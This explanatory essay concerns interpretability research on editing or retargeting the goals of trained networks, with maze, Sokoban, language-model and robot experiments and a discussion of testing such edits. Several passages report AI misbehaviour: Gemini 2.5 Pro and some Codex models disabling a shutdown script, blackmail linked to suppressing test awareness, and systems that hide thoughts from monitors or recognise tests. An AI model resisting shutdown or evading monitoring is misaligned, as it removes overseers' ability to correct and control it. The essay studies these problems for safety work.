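Suppose the concept is within 1 point of the truth for a million ordinary plans, the best of which is worth 100. But it gives a value of 200 to one strange plan that is worth nothing. This mistake barely affects the average error, and a test on a thousand random plans would almost certainly miss it, but a thorough search would choose the strange plan. Wentworth's own example is the story of a Soviet nail factory whose managers were judged by the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of useless tacks. When planners switched to judging by weight, the factory made large lumps of metal.

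Goal retargeting requires more precision than steering. A steering vector that also slightly represents an unrelated property may cause small side effects on many inputs. If the goal of a strong search contains the same small error, the search may find the rare plans for which the error is largest.

### When the concepts change

A model that keeps learning may revise the concept its goal refers to. Philosophers and AI researchers call the most serious cases ontological crises. Before Newton, an engineer could have designed a machine to carry as little "weight" as possible. Physicists later distinguished an object's mass, which is the same everywhere, from the force it exerts on whatever supports it. On Earth the two increase together, but in orbit loads press on nothing. If the machine's goal were reinterpreted as minimising that force, it could carry any load in orbit, whereas it would behave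 much as before if the goal were reinterpreted as minimising mass.

An edit could fail here in two ways. If the search stores its own copy of the concept's activation, the goal may become outdated as the model's understanding improves. If the search looks the concept up each time, the goal will improve with the concept, but it will also change if the concept drifts towards something the designers did not want. A comment on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* adds that new plans cause the same difficulty as new knowledge, because an inventive system may consider actions so unlike anything in its training that its concepts do not clearly apply to them.

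The natural abstraction hypothesis offers some hope. People kept the concept of a tree when they learned about cells and atoms, and Wentworth expects natural concepts to survive such changes in the underlying theory. A goal also has to refer to the right thing in the world. In *The Plan* (2023), he points out that someone who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, not just to believe that it is. A search aimed at the model's internal estimate of the tree's health could succeed by corrupting the estimate.

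Wentworth expects that engineers would have to keep retargeting a system throughout training, starting when its search is only partly formed, so that it does not become dangerous before they act. Retargeting this early would not avoid the problem, because the system may not yet have learned the concept they want it to pursue.

### What Wentworth and Lorell say is missing

In their December 2025 plan, Wentworth and Lorell still hoped to understand abstraction well enough to read a network's concepts reliably, find a good target among them and retarget the search. They described this as a typical example from a range of possible plans. They focused on abstraction because they expected nearly every plan to depend on understanding it.

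Wentworth and Lorell's main result so far is a theory of natural latents. A natural latent is, roughly, a quantity that someone could work out from any of several parts of a system and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. In the gas, an observer would measure roughly the same temperature in any small region, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about a distant region by studying a nearby one. The theory helps identify which information matters over long distances. Wentworth and Lorell say it does not yet explain how a mind should represent that information, what laws connect the high-level quantities, or how to fill in realistic details from a high-level summary.

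They know even less about networks. They want a theory of how training turns patterns in the world into structures inside a model, so researchers would know which structures to read. They list several mathematical tools that might help, but say none directly addresses the core of the problem. The hope in the 2023 plan was for a theorem linking the patterns to the structures, but even with that theorem, the existence of a general-purpose search would remain a separate assumption.

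Some readers of the 2025 plan thought it overstated how close such a theory was. One argued that concepts depend on so many features of a mind that seeking a single theory of them is like seeking a formula for a strong economy. Another objected that singular learning theory, one of the tools on the list, describes an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, whereas real training changes the weights in small steps and can reach only some solutions. Wentworth and Lorell themselves described the work on networks as wide open, so finding the concept and the search, as the third premise requires, is still a research goal.

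## Experiments that change goals and plans inside trained networks

Researchers have edited trained networks to make them head for a different place, take a different route or do a different task, but most of these edits change something smaller than a goal.

Suppose an agent is walking through a maze to reach some cheese. An engineer could change the network's representation of the cheese's location, the agent's planned route, or its goal. In a single maze, all three edits might send the agent down the same corridor, but their effects differ when conditions change.

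| What the edit changes | If a new wall blocks the way | In a new maze |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived location of the cheese | Finds another way to the false location | Needs a new false location |
| Plan | Makes a new plan to reach the cheese | Needs a new plan |
| Lasting objective, from cheese to the exit | Finds another way to the exit | Goes to the exit |

Only a change of lasting objective would be goal retargeting in Wentworth's sense.

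### Moving the cheese inside a network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in random mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

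Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4 per cent accuracy, so the choice was not random. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which still mattered after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, even though being close to cheese behind a wall doesn't help an agent that has to follow corridors. The researchers conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context.

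The network has 128 channels about halfway through. Each is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to the layout of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. The researchers looked at pictures of these channels and found 11 that were most active where the cheese was. They then set one activation in one of these channels to a large positive value. The agent often walked to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. At other times it didn't go there, just as it sometimes doesn't go to real cheese.

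A value set by hand may never occur naturally, so the researchers also patched the 11 channels with activations from other mazes. Patching changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect the agent mainly, though not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

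Another measure gives weaker evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location. Averaged over all the squares in 30 mazes, patching from random mazes changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by 1.26 per cent, and patching from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88 per cent. So most of the change occurred even when the location matched. For 11 randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent, so there is no sign that those channels carry the location. The average may understate the role of the cheese, because it includes many squares where the cheese's position hardly affects the next move.

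### Why editing every known copy was not enough

To compare edits, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese and tried to send the agent to each square in turn. They multiplied the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the square, then took the root that corresponds to the number of moves:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

This gives an average probability per step, so long and short paths are comparable. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. The difference compounds over a path. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk the whole path without a detour 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.6 per cent at 0.695.

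Editing all 11 channels made the agent easier to redirect than editing one, so the other ten evidently carry some of the same information about the cheese's location. Placing real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, and Mini and colleagues infer that the network has further mechanisms for tracking cheese that they did not find. This is plausible, but the edits may also have imitated cheese poorly, since they changed only one activation per channel and real cheese may produce a more complex pattern. Patching the patterns that real cheese produces into all 11 channels and measuring the same path probabilities would help to separate the two explanations.

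The edit also left in place the agent's tendency to head for the top-right corner, and redirecting the agent became harder the further the chosen square was from the path to that corner.

Subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between an agent's activations with and without cheese in a maze, made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese. The edit does not seem to have weakened a general tendency to seek cheese, although it looks more like a change of objective than the other experiments do. A vector from one maze seemed to work in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which should not have mattered if the general tendency had weakened. Subtracting the vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, and adding it did not make the agent seek cheese more.

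A similar vector for the top-right corner made the agent more likely to go there. The researchers suspect that it raises the corner's priority. But they computed it by comparing the original maze with a version in which the agent could reach a higher square at the top right, so the vector may instead make the network represent a path that isn't there. The clearest successes in this network therefore came from changing a perceived location.

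### Overwriting a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, examines a network that learned the game without a built-in model of how moves change the board. The network has three layers. Each layer stores 32 activations for each of the board's 64 squares and updates them three times before every move.

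Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at each square. Some predicted whether the agent would later step onto the square, and from which direction. Others predicted whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected paths for the agent and the boxes, and these plans improved when the researchers made the agent wait before its first move.

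A probe has one vector for each possible answer. To overwrite part of the plan, the researchers added the vector for the answer they wanted to the activations at a square. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and the vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. For comparison, they tried the same edits with random vectors of similar length.

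| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's route, though their results varied widely. At the third layer, they succeeded in an average of 27.8 per cent of levels, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five random sets, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than two-thirds of the levels. Each level had only two routes, so an edit that just stopped the agent from taking the short one could leave it with the long one. The result for the box's route at the third layer is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

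These edits changed the agent's plan. The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, but in their examples the probes detected a plan along that route after the edit. The agent's objective must have stayed the same, because an edit counted as a success only if the agent still put every box on a target. The researchers added the "never" vectors again at every step, so the experiment does not show whether a single edit would have survived the agent's replanning.

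### Individual channels that hold the path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed the internals of another Sokoban network with the same design. They found that it stores its plan in individual channels, so researchers can read the plan without a probe. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

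They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

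The researchers then edited channels to change the move the agent was about to make. Editing the channels for box movements succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for editing with a probe's vectors. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels succeeded 53.2 per cent of the time and using the probe's vectors 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that correlated with the plan but had no causal role. Editing the channels for the agent's movements succeeded less often than editing those for boxes, partly because the agent's channels matter only when it isn't pushing a box.

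Edits to channels that hold only the agent's next move were the most reliable, with a success rate of 99.7 per cent. A high success rate is therefore a poor measure of how much of a plan an edit controls.

Because the plan is in separate channels, the researchers could work out part of the planning method from the weights. The network starts short path segments next to boxes and targets. Kernels, which are small grids of weights, then extend each segment one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. A segment that hits a wall receives a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases it. If two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

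This knowledge also allowed an edit that improved the planner without changing its goal. On boards much larger than those in training, the paths faded before they connected. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares wide, compared with 15 before.

### Whether the Sokoban network has a replaceable goal

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network is a learned optimiser, as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. They cite its internal planning and the activations in its path channels, which they compare to estimates of how good each move is. Targets create positive values, obstacles create negative ones, and the network chooses between paths by comparing these values.

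The evidence that the network plans is strong, but the case for comparing its plan to a stored objective is weaker. In training, the agent lost a small amount of reward with each step, so it learned to prefer short routes. Yet the path channels do not record a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because the segments of that route connect first. To check this, the researchers started the network with two unfinished plans, each two squares short of the target. One route was 13 squares long and the other seven, and the network chose the longer one. Someone who wanted to change the preference for short routes would have to change how paths spread, because the plan contains no number that represents it.

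The network's main aim, putting boxes on targets, may be just as hard to replace. Eight channels mostly mark the positions of targets, boxes and the agent. An engineer could perhaps mark an ordinary square as a target, and the network might then build a path to it. But this would only change a perceived location, like moving the cheese. The rule that boxes belong on targets seems to be part of the weights that start paths at targets and stop them there. Changing the objective would make the network push boxes to some other kind of square on every new level, without a separate edit for each.

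In Wentworth's terms, this planner can take many target positions, but nobody has shown that it can take many kinds of goal. Taufeeque and colleagues also cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why small, irrelevant changes to a level sometimes alter its route. They found the same main structures in four more networks trained separately, so the planning method does not seem to be specific to one training run.

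### Planning the end of a line of verse

A language model produces one token at a time, but it may plan a later word in advance. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending with "rabbit". Editing an internal feature for "rabbit" changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

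Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if it includes both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes a particular word to appear later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits that word. A model that wrote an unsuitable line and then forced in a rhyme would show only forward planning.

Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word would be "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an". It had features for the planned word, and suppressing them made "an" less likely. Strengthening such features made "an" much more likely in the models that got the answer wrong, at least those with four billion parameters or more. The effects were much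 weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the feature for "accountant" seems to work partly by activating other features that favour "an".

Couplets gave a different result. The researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added features for a new one. The larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. To test for backward planning, the researchers took lines written with and without the edit, removed the last words, and steered the model towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases. The edit had changed the rhyme, but it had not made the earlier words in the line lead to it any better.

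Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for where such a plan might be in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a prompt whose first line ended with a different sound, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word.

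Only Gemma-3-27B had a causally active planning site at the line break. Patching one layer there produced the new rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time, whereas patching every layer there in the other 13 models produced it at most 7 per cent of the time. Most of those models responded when the researchers patched the last word of the first line, so they apparently attend back to that word when producing a rhyme. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's finding that features for the end of a line make Qwen-3 models attend to the previous line. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues had also found, using steering vectors, that most open models with up to about 30 billion parameters depend on the last word of the first line.

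In Gemma-3-27B, the effect moved from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced the move to attention heads that copy information from the word to the line break. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. Patching the five that attended most strongly to the last word produced the new rhyme 46 per cent of the time, and a stricter test that isolated the route through them gave 57 per cent. Random sets of heads had no effect. These rates are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts, but a separate test with steering vectors and far more prompts found the same move.

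Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, so their result shows forward planning but not whether Gemma-3-27B also adapts the earlier words. Either way, the edit changes the planned ending of one line and leaves the model's aim of writing a rhyming couplet unchanged.

### A language model that navigates a grid

Language-model agents usually receive their goal in a prompt. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid drawn in text. The model could see the whole grid and chose one move at a time.

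Non-linear probes recovered a map of the grid from the model's activations with about 70 to 76 per cent accuracy. On 11-by-11 grids, where these probes did best, a linear probe reached only 39 per cent. The probes often placed the agent or the goal on several neighbouring squares, which blurred the map. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a failure to pursue the goal. But overall, about 87 per cent of the model's moves were correct on the real grid and only 82.5 per cent on the decoded map, so the map is an imperfect guide to what the model uses. The researchers attribute this partly to forcing the probes to choose one square each for the agent and the goal.

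The researchers then tried to change the model's moves by patching in activations from grids with the agent or the goal in a different place. This worked only when they patched all layers at once, at either the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect.

Successfully patching activations at every layer provides little evidence of where the model represents the goal. Later tokens get information about the grid only through the activations at the grid tokens, so replacing those activations at every layer is nearly the same as changing the prompt. Replacing the activations at every layer just before the answer is close to replacing the decision. Arghal and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and leave open the causal link between the decoded map and the model's behaviour.

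An object unrelated to the goal in the prompt also influenced the model. When the researchers added a useless key to the grid, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Editing the model's representation of the goal square would not necessarily remove this habit.

### Editing the reasoning instead of the activations

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests that the model's written reasoning is easier to edit than its activations. The researchers used the same model on a grid with a locked door and a key. They inserted part of the reasoning the model had written for one decision into another, then made the model choose a move at once. The choice followed the inserted text. Edits to activations during the reasoning gave only limited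 control, even though probes could read the edited information very accurately.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points and recorded which move it favoured. Its preference typically became final about halfway through the reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the text also contained a clear commitment, the preference settled first, typically about 520 tokens earlier. The model therefore seems to settle on a move well before writing it down. Something in its activations or earlier text must already favour that move, but the researchers' activation edits did not capture enough of it to control the choice reliably.

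Inserting different reasoning changes the model's plan for a single move. At the next move, the model receives a new description of the grid and no record of its earlier moves, so these experiments cannot show whether an edit would last.

### Giving a robot a different task

In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) came closer to replacing a goal. They studied OpenVLA, which takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements as a series of tokens. In their simulation, ten tasks shared the same scene, so only the instruction determined which one the robot should do. They tried to make the robot do a different task without changing the instruction.

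Patching showed where information about the task affected the first movement token. At layer 8, nearly all of the effect came from the instruction tokens. From layer 16 onwards, most of it came from the last token of the prompt. These results might suggest that an engineer should edit the last token at layer 16.

That edit almost completely changed the first component of the movement, but it transferred at most 4 per cent of the change in any of the other five. The model generates the components one after another, and it can still use the unedited instruction when it generates the later ones. The robot did not do the other task in any of the 18 runs with this patch. The edit would have looked successful in a test that measured only the first token.

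| Edit | Runs in which the robot did the other task |
|---|---|
| Fixed vector at the instruction tokens, layer 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed vectors or patches made once before each movement, layers 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| Patching every movement token as well, layer 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Patching every movement token as well, layer 24 | 15 of 18 |

The fixed vector at layer 8 is the most practical of these edits, because the researchers computed it from other runs. For the patches at layer 24, they also had to run the model with the other instruction to get the activations. Most of the tests used only three pairs of tasks. Even zero successes in 18 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18 per cent.

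The representation that these edits change is also cruder than an ordinary goal. When told not to do a task, as in "do not put the bowl on the stove", the robot did it anyway in 79 per cent of runs. A probe trained to read the goal gave similar readings for "do X" and "do not do X". OpenVLA's training on these tasks had included no negated instructions, which may explain the failure. But an engineer using such a probe to find the robot's goal would find the task named in the instruction, even if the instruction forbade it.

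Of all these experiments, this one changed the most behaviour, since the robot carried out a whole different task and adjusted its movements along the way. It still did not show a change to a lasting objective. The model receives the instruction again before each movement, so it does not need to keep a goal of its own, and the edits only exchanged one familiar task for another. Its range of goals may also be narrow. When instructed to use new combinations of objects and places, the robot instead did a similar task from its training in 5 of 24 runs. In one case, it put the bowl on the stove although the instruction named the cream cheese.

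## How much causal knowledge each kind of edit needs

An engineer can delete a direction without knowing what normally sets its value. To replace a goal, the engineer has to know how the search uses it, because the search will also use it in situations nobody has tested. The table compares these two edits with steering.

| | Directional ablation | Activation steering | Goal retargeting |
|---|---|---|---|
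| What must researchers identify? | A direction that carries most of the signal, and any backup routes | A direction that later layers respond to as intended, and a safe range of strengths | The search, the place that holds its outermost goal, and the concept to put there |
| How much error is tolerable? | Often a lot, if the behaviour depends on a threshold | Some, but side effects grow with strength | Very little, if the search is strong |
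| Is a partial success useful? | Usually, unless the remaining cases are the dangerous ones | Usually | Sometimes, but the system may still pursue its old goal |
| How would failure show? | The behaviour persists or returns, or the text becomes incoherent | The target behaviour does not change on some inputs, or other behaviours change | Possibly not until the old and new goals conflict |
| What test would catch it? | New kinds of input, such as tool calls, and structure-matched controls | Measuring many behaviours at several strengths | Situations in which the old goal, the new goal and near misses lead to different actions |

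How much causal knowledge an edit needs depends on its purpose as well as its type. Ablating a direction to find out whether it affects deception requires much less knowledge than ablating it to make a model safe. Barez and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imagined report that a deception circuit has been completely removed, when a backup pathway has emerged after the removal. The ablation would still be good evidence that the circuit contributed to deception, but the model could still deceive through the backup pathway.

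### Matching the evidence to the task

Evidence about a network's concepts usually fits several answers equally well. Joshi and colleagues propose a more formal way to compare tasks, based on how much of this ambiguity is acceptable for each task. Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, Venkatesh and Kurapath treat a steering vector and its double as the same direction, because doubling the vector changes nothing if the steering strength is halved.

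Suppose a chatbot's activations encode the warmth w, formality f and accuracy a of its reply. A method for finding concepts returns three numbers, each of which may be a mixture of w, f and a.

- With **affine** identification, any concept may be mixed with any other, and constants may be added, as long as the mixing is linear and reversible.
- With **blockwise** identification, related concepts such as warmth and formality may be mixed with each other, but not with accuracy.
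- With **elementwise** identification, each number corresponds to one concept, although its scale is unknown.

A linear classifier can read warmth perfectly in all three cases. In the first row of the table below, it subtracts the third number from the first. Steering by adding the classifier's weights to the numbers has different effects across the three cases.

| Identification | Numbers returned | Weights added | Effect on the reply |
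|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | w + a, f, a | (1, 0, −1) | Warmth +2, accuracy −1 |
| Blockwise | w + f, f, a | (1, −1, 0) | Warmth +2, formality −1 |
| Elementwise | 2w, f, a | (1, 0, 0) | Warmth +0.5 |

Joshi and colleagues suggest that affine identification is enough for sorting inputs into two classes, that steering needs blockwise identification, and that editing a piece of knowledge needs elementwise identification. A developer who wants a friendlier chatbot may not mind if it also becomes less formal, but will mind if it becomes less accurate. Someone correcting one fact wants even closely related facts to stay the same.

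They offer this as a starting point for research, and ask which classes are the weakest that work in practice. The classes are not strict minimums, because good labelled data can make up for weak identification. In the affine row, for example, suppose the developer has examples of warm and cold replies that are equally formal and accurate. The difference in means changes only the first number, so steering along it raises warmth alone.

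### Placing ablation and retargeting

Joshi and colleagues do not say where ablation and retargeting belong, so what follows is an inference from their scheme.

Ablation seems to need blockwise identification at most. Removing a whole block removes the behaviour even if nobody can separate the concepts inside it, though it also removes the related concepts. Suppressing refusal may need less, since ablating a direction that only partly matches the signal can bring the signal below the threshold. However, the scheme only describes which answers fit the evidence equally well. It doesn't cover how large an error an edit can tolerate or whether the model can produce the behaviour another way.

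Retargeting needs at least elementwise identification. Blockwise identification would probably not separate "what the user wants" from "what the user will approve of", and a strong search could exploit the difference between them.

Even elementwise identification may be too weak, because it leaves the scale of each concept unknown. Scale doesn't matter when a search has a single concept V as its goal, since the plan that maximises V also maximises 2V, although using −V would reverse the goal. But in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth expects that researchers will have to write the goal in terms of the model's concepts. If that goal combines several concepts, it depends on their relative scales. Suppose plan A scores 3 for honesty and 1 for usefulness, while plan B scores 1 and 4. With equal weights, B wins by 5 to 4. If the number that represents honesty in the model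 is twice the honesty score, A wins by 7 to 6. An engineer would therefore need to find the right concepts and also measure how the model scales them.

### Schemes that can use weak tools

Wentworth had noticed that people who propose other safety schemes tend to add that better interpretability tools would make the schemes work better. He wanted to know what excellent tools could do by themselves. Rohin Shah objected that retargeting depends much more on good tools than the other schemes do, since those schemes also get some benefit from poor tools.

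Shah's example was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the arguments. Even if the tools can show only whether particular neurons are active, one debater could use them as evidence that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens and may be planning an attack. The judge could weigh this alongside other evidence. He argued that such weak tools are no use at all for retargeting.

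Retargeting also requires researchers to find the concept, the search and the place that holds the outermost goal. If they have an independent 80 per cent chance of finding each one correctly, they find all three only 51 per cent of the time. A monitor that detected 51 per cent of dangerous plans would be worth having, but a 49 per cent chance of giving a powerful system the wrong goal, or leaving its old one, is too high for the edit to be worth making.

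Wentworth's post contains a partial answer. If networks lack concepts that people can recognise, interpretability may fail altogether, which would hurt the other schemes too. But this doesn't address the case Shah described, where the concepts exist but the tools for finding them are poor.

The experiments on small networks suggest that Shah's "at all" is too strong, because researchers partly controlled these networks without fully understanding them. Editing a single cheese channel often redirected the maze agent, and a fixed vector at one layer made the robot do a different task in most runs.

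These edits changed a perceived location or a task rather than a lasting goal, but their failures still support the more important part of Shah's argument. When an edit failed, the maze agent still tended to head for the top-right corner, and the robot produced parts of two different movements. Neither system pursued a weaker version of the new goal. That may be acceptable in a game, where someone can run the agent again.

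Shah acknowledged that, under some assumptions, weak tools might not reduce the most extreme risks at all. A system capable enough to cause a catastrophe might also be able to hide its thoughts from a crude monitor. In that case, every scheme would need strong tools, and retargeting would be at less of a disadvantage.

### Judging an edit by its results

The engineer still has to decide when the evidence for an edit is good enough. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes judging methods by their results on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that track progress towards a goal for future ones. Above all, success on a proxy task should make researchers believe they have moved closer to that goal.

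The team's experience with sparse autoencoders strongly supports this standard. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and measured progress by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. The scores improved, but the team learned little about whether the autoencoders were useful. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few sparse features would cope better with unfamiliar data, which proved mostly false.

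In another case, the team changed only the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer, and had been warned that the computer would shut down before the work was finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time. They had tested a causal explanation without any knowledge of the model's activations.

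Joshi and colleagues reply that a result on a proxy task applies more widely only if it rules out other explanations that would produce success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. In the shutdown case, for example, follow-up work by the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. Google DeepMind speculates that models specialised for coding may treat the script as a puzzle. Confusion and a liking for coding puzzles could each explain why a model disables the script, but the clearer prompt addresses only confusion.

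Both sides also cite the failure of sparse-autoencoder probes on unfamiliar data. Google DeepMind takes it as evidence of the value of testing a method on a task. Joshi and colleagues argue that the training data had not determined which features would generalise, so researchers could have used theory to predict the failure. Their case would be stronger if they had predicted such failures before seeing them. They accept that extensive testing partly addresses the problem, and they leave checking their framework's predictions in advance to future work.

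The two positions are closer in practice than they sound. Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, accepts that a vector meant to suppress awareness of being tested might change conduct directly, and wants researchers to check for this. It also reports that several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading to blackmail. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish between vectors with different effects on conduct just by checking whether the model mentions being tested. To choose between them, researchers need to rule out rival explanations, as Joshi and colleagues recommend.

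### When a proxy stops working

Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, mostly supports the pragmatic approach but identifies a gap in it. A proxy can stop tracking the real goal without visible signs. Google DeepMind warns about this and gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a test made of such statements but miss strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers regularly try to break their own proxies, but Amer objects that it does not say who should do this, when or how.

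This criticism is fair, though a theory of identification would not completely solve the problem either. Researchers can use such a theory to work out which assumption to check, but they may have no data from the future system to check it on.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) makes the best case for aiming at full understanding. Gao compares an unexplained fix to changing a program's settings until it happens to work. Nobody knows when such a fix will stop working, but knowing why a fix works gives a better idea of which changes would break it. He wants explanations of a behaviour to identify components that are necessary and sufficient for it, and to keep passing stricter tests.

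Nobody is close to meeting this standard. Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures his field has devised. A commenter argued that full understanding is impossible, because it would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates the explanation. Gao accepts that it may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

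A detailed explanation can also be wrong. Barez and colleagues describe studies of networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team explained the algorithm the networks had learned. A second team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete. Careful researchers can disagree even about networks trained on one mathematical task, so an explanation of a large language model's goal should not replace testing.

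Understanding and testing are more useful together. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that studying a model's internals can show whether success on several tasks comes from one general ability or from separate shortcuts, which scores alone cannot show. It cites models trained to judge how two sentences are related. Their training data allowed them to guess the answer from only one of the sentences, but later work found that they did not necessarily rely on this shortcut. An engineer can likewise use a causal explanation, even an incomplete one, to decide which tests of an edit are worth running.

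### A thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an edit passes 1,000 tests without a single failure. If it fails on a fraction p of inputs, and the tests are independent random samples of those inputs, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^1000

This equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. The engineer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.3 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

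A failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent may be good enough for a chatbot's tone. If a chatbot edited to be friendlier writes a million replies a day, up to about 3,000 of them might be curt. Each curt reply does little harm, and users can notice the problem and report it. Almost any reply also shows the chatbot's tone, so nearly all the tests provide evidence about whether the edit worked.

The same limit is much less reassuring for an agent's goal. If an agent has an independent 0.3 per cent chance of failing on each decision, it has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 decisions. One failure could be serious if the agent can spend money, delete files or change its own instructions.

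Many tests also provide no evidence about which goal an agent has. Suppose an engineer changes an agent's goal from maximising sales to serving customers, and the two goals recommend the same action in 990 of 1,000 tests. An agent that had kept its old goal would pass all 990. Only the other ten distinguish the goals, and passing all ten is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent in situations where the goals conflict. An engineer who knows which goals the agent might have learned can design more tests in which they conflict. If the agent passed a hundred of them without a failure, the limit would fall to about 3 per cent.

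None of these limits applies to inputs unlike those in the tests. The agent might behave well only when a person approves its purchases. If a person approved every purchase in the tests, the agent could pass all 1,000 and still fail every time it acts alone. The same problem arises if the agent can recognise tests.

Barez and colleagues warn that edits can fail unnoticed in use, because a steering vector that stops working produces no error message. They recommend tracking the vector's performance on live data and switching to a conservative response when it fails. This is practical for edits to tone, because an automatic classifier can check every reply. For edits to a goal, monitoring would have to detect that a plan serves the wrong goal before the agent carries it out, which requires some of the same knowledge as the retargeting.
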